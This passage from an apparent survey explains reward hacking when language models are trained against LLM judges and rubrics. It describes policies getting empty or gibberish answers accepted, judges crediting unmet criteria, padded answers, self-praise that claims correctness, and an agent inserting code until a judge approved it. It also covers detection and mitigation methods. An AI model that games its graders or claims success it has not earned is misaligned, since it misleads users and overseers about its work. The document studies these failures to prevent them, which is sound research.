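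Checker errors are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker wrongly accepted answers that used the word "python", and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found that wrongly accepting answers does more harm than wrongly rejecting them, with damage growing 2.3 times as steeply with wrong acceptances as with wrong rejections.

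Common training methods make this worse on hard questions. They compare several answers to the same question and compute

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a policy writes seven honest but wrong answers and an eighth that is just a colon, which the judge accepts. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the colon has an advantage of 2.6. If six of the seven honest answers had been right, the colon's advantage would have been 0.4. Training therefore reinforces an empty answer most when the policy's honest answers are rarely right.

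Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems ten times, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five runs the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of 8,000 answers, which they count as a collapse. Across these runs and ten on school arithmetic, 88 percent of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. A policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and none of its three runs collapsed, though the judge still wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 answers in each.

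The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B to reject strings of the kind that had fooled it. None of the ten mathematics runs with the retrained judge collapsed, and wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 per run to 42. This is better evidence that this kind of training works than a test on fixed answers, but it covers only one judge, one small policy and mathematics.

A judge can also pass a test on fixed answers but fail when used to reward a policy in training. General-Verifier rejected nearly all of Li and colleagues' strings, yet all five runs that used it for rewards collapsed. When the policy's solutions broke off before the end, General-Verifier generated the missing answer and accepted it. Huang and colleagues' untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 24 percent of empty symbols in a direct test, but the policy never exploited this. After they trained that judge to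 check answers more accurately, a policy learned to get single brackets and long stretches of gibberish accepted. A different judge, trained to give only a direct verdict, showed no such failure.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an AI agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions until the LLM judge wrongly approved them. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

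No one appears to have published a test of the ten empty answers on the leading models of 2026, and Li and colleagues left commercial models out of their study. The closest evidence is from *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), which tested attacks meant to mislead GPT-5.4-mini as it graded school arithmetic. The attacks succeeded much less often when the model reasoned first, but some still worked.

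## Training against rubrics scored by a language model

Many requests to a chatbot, such as a question about a symptom, have no single right answer to check against. For these, developers can write a rubric for each question and have an LLM judge decide which criteria an answer meets. The policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe using such criteria in training or data preparation.

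### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge gives a yes or no verdict on each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compute

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights,

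counting every weight as positive. The table applies this to an answer about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The weights are invented, but the criteria are adapted from a real rubric that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) print in *Rubric Dropout*.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Met | 5 |
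| Says cases peak between ages 2 and 3 | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Contains the phrase "ligament laxity" | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Adds unrelated treatment details | −2 | Fault avoided | 2 |

The reward is 7/12, or 0.58. Working the phrase "ligament laxity" into the answer would raise it to 0.75.

Shan and Shao prefer rubrics to a single score partly because developers can see which criteria earned the reward and change what the reward covers. A rubric should also be harder to exploit. A reward model with a length bias adds points for length on every question, but under a rubric a longer answer gains nothing unless it meets another criterion. In the example, an answer with the wrong ages could earn at most 4 of the 12 points, however polished it was.

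This protection fails if the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or if the criteria leave out something important. Some criteria also directly reward surface features. One of the sixteen criteria in the full rubric for the elbow question calls for a brief, direct statement, but others require a numbered list of anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and at least two uses of each medical name for the condition.

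### Credit for criteria that answers do not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions. In each field they compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

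Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects 8 of that weight, the rate is 40 percent. The measure leaves out criteria that the original model already met so that it focuses on what the model learns in training.

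| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge again started near 39 percent in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise without the answers getting worse overall, because it also goes up when a policy runs out of real improvements to make. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the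 strong judge reached 0.32 on HealthBench and stayed there.

The strong judge agreed with human experts' marks about as well as the individual panel models did. Some of the 15 to 28 percent under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's errors, although this is less likely because all three panel models had to agree.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of error. One of the medical criteria, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

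- **Partial fulfilment (36 percent of cases).** The answer compares the two increases but does not mention dilution.
- **Unstated content (35 percent).** The answer never makes the comparison, and the judge infers it from the context.
- **Imprecise matching (29 percent).** The answer discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the topic in place of the specific claim.

In all three cases, a response can earn credit for relevant vocabulary without the required content, much as answers containing keywords did on Edgenuity. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Language models also sorted the errors into types, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference in the number of errors.

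### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

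| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this split. About 90 percent of their weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and stylistic features, and less than 9 percent was on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that belong in an answer about pregnancy, but not every false or irrelevant statement that someone might add. A policy can therefore keep adding sentences that might meet a criterion, with little risk of losing points.

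During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria met, weighted by importance, rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of criteria met for avoiding faults fell from 52 to 50 percent. Safety disclaimers, which can be the same on every question, gained the most of any category, rising from 26 to 60 percent.

However, the instructions given to the judges without the rubric favored short answers. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they rated, and the factual rating depended on the number of false claims, so a long answer would get a lower factual rating than a short one with the same proportion of errors. Answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was hardly related to the number of criteria met. A patient might reasonably prefer some of the longer answers,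 and no people took part in this comparison. The fall in conciseness is too large to dismiss, but the overall preference depends partly on how much a reader minds length.

A comparison on HealthBench questions also points to length. There the trained policy's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original model's, instead of 2.8 times. Excluding ties, judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent of those questions.

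A rubric can also require a false claim, especially when a language model writes it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked for rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

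Across 150 such questions, dishonest answers scored at least as high as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. The attacking model could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally cannot. The measured rate also depends on how the researchers check for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three versions of the check gave rates of 33, 67 and 76 percent.

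### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or which of a judge's many preferences raised its score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a strict three-part format. The rubric score, without the bonus, served as the measure of quality. It came from another language model, so it may have had biases of its own.

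Exploitation began when the bonus had clearly pulled the reward away from the rubric score and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds for these two signs and took the most frequent starting step. They ran each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench questions. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs:

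| Tasks and planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers had a feature during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 1 means no association. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a poor one.

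Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios were exploited sooner. Training makes everything about a high-scoring answer more likely, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common even before the bonus has much effect. A feature found mostly in poor answers becomes more common only if the bonus is large enough to offset those answers' low rubric scores.

Six runs are too few to distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the policy used some features more often to begin with. The policy never exploited two biases, toward friendly closings in the instruction tasks and toward the three-part format on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues themselves suggest this was because those features were rare.

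Experiments with answer checkers suggest that how often a policy produces a kind of bad answer helps determine which kind it exploits first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a policy produced each kind of empty or evasive answer by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern in 2 percent of answers that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns 1.2 rewards per 100 answers, while one in 1 percent of answers that it accepts 90 percent of the time earns 0.9. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product, whereas the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers had made these patterns more common before training because the original policy almost never produced them.

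Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of top-scoring answers. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95 percent of the time with words, closings and self-praise, but only 66 percent of the time with the format. The model had to learn the format before it could earn the bonus consistently. A more capable model would probably need less practice, so a difficult format offers little lasting protection against exploitation.

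Exploitation also reduced what the policies gained from training. The table shows scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, for policies trained on the instruction tasks, and on HealthBench for the others:

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
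| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for friendly closing | not exploited | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage in both columns, leaving the policies well below the untrained model. Two of the HealthBench policies still finished slightly above the untrained model, so exploitation had cancelled most of their improvement. On Arena-Hard, a general test with an LLM judge, the self-praising policy from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge gave higher scores for the same features.

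Policies also learn self-praise without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) flagged 3,082 answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Their average rubric score was 0.83, but it fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone. That judge may also have been stricter in other ways, so self-praise may not explain the whole drop.

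### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A better training judge gave the clearest improvement in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It wrongly gave credit far less often, and overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, fell less. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale instead of 2.26, and in science by 0.31 instead of 1.65. But no judge can deduct points for faults that the rubric doesn't mention. A better judge also costs more, and it has to score every answer the policy writes during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Yang and colleagues used only for periodic checks, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

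Another option is to stop before exploitation takes over. Gao and colleagues had shown that true quality can peak while the reward keeps rising, but finding the peak normally requires a trusted judge. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate it from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric, and take the average difference per token:

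gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. As the gap moves towards zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like the ones it writes with it. The answers written with the rubric are a good target because the panel gave them high scores throughout training.

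In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward did not indicate this peak and was still at or near its highest at the end.

In the medical run with the weak judge, stopping at the peak would have improved the panel's score by only about 2 points out of 100. By then the policy had already learned to get a lot of undeserved credit. The gap also can't be used to detect what a rubric leaves out, because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

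Wang and colleagues tried to detect exploitation from the training logs instead. They built an AI agent that compares answers from different stages of training and looks for features that become more common. It found all six cases, for about five cents per run. It estimated when exploitation began to within 16 steps in five cases, but was 82 steps late in the sixth, the format that spread gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each stage separately missed three of the six. But each run had only one planted bias, and several at once would be harder to identify.

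### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step. It scores all the answers to a question at that step on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. The selection changes the next time the question comes up.

Randomly leaving out criteria is meant to make a trick that satisfies only one criterion less dependable. Suppose one answer leads the others by 4 points because it meets one criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 4 points because it meets four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead disappears half the time, while the second disappears only when all four criteria are left out, about 6 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition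 and have not shown that it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy on new questions:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
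| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak but reduced the decline afterwards. But dropping 60 percent of the criteria in medicine gave a later average of 27.7, worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers gave an even lower average, 27.0.

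The science result is fairly convincing because scores rose by more than 6 points at both dropout rates. The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Almost every setting had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50 percent dropout had two in the medical experiment. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the policy trained without dropout averaged 23.2.

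A rubric may also state the same requirement several times. The elbow rubric has three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children. If each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still raises the score. A variant called Block Dropout leaves out similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparisons. But the largest gain came from comparing it with the worse of two repeated runs of ordinary dropout, and neither Block Dropout run scored higher than the better one.

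With half of the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, the training judge still gave undeserved credit on 37 percent of the test criteria, down from 40 percent, according to the stronger judge. Dropout reduces the reward for exploiting existing loopholes, but it doesn't correct the judge or add missing criteria.

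### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RubricArmor, a system that looks for missing rubric criteria before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If another model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

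In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a criterion about the city's location, and that answer no longer gets full marks.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing faulty answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

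The researchers then used rubrics for 2,000 questions to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On AlpacaEval, it raised one policy's length-controlled win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best rival. RubricArmor also led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests the gains did not come only from longer or more heavily formatted answers. This is indirect evidence of less exploitation, because the researchers did not measure the exploitation rate or track a reference judge's scores during training.

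Repairing a rubric takes many calls to language models, and if the model that confirms faults makes a mistake, the repair can add a bad criterion. The repairs also cover only the faults that the attacking model finds. After the repair in the Paris example, a policy could still get the city's population wrong without losing any points.

Blocking one exploit can also lead a policy to use another, as with bias substitution in reward models. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns that had fooled the judge. In all four, the policy exploited a different pattern.
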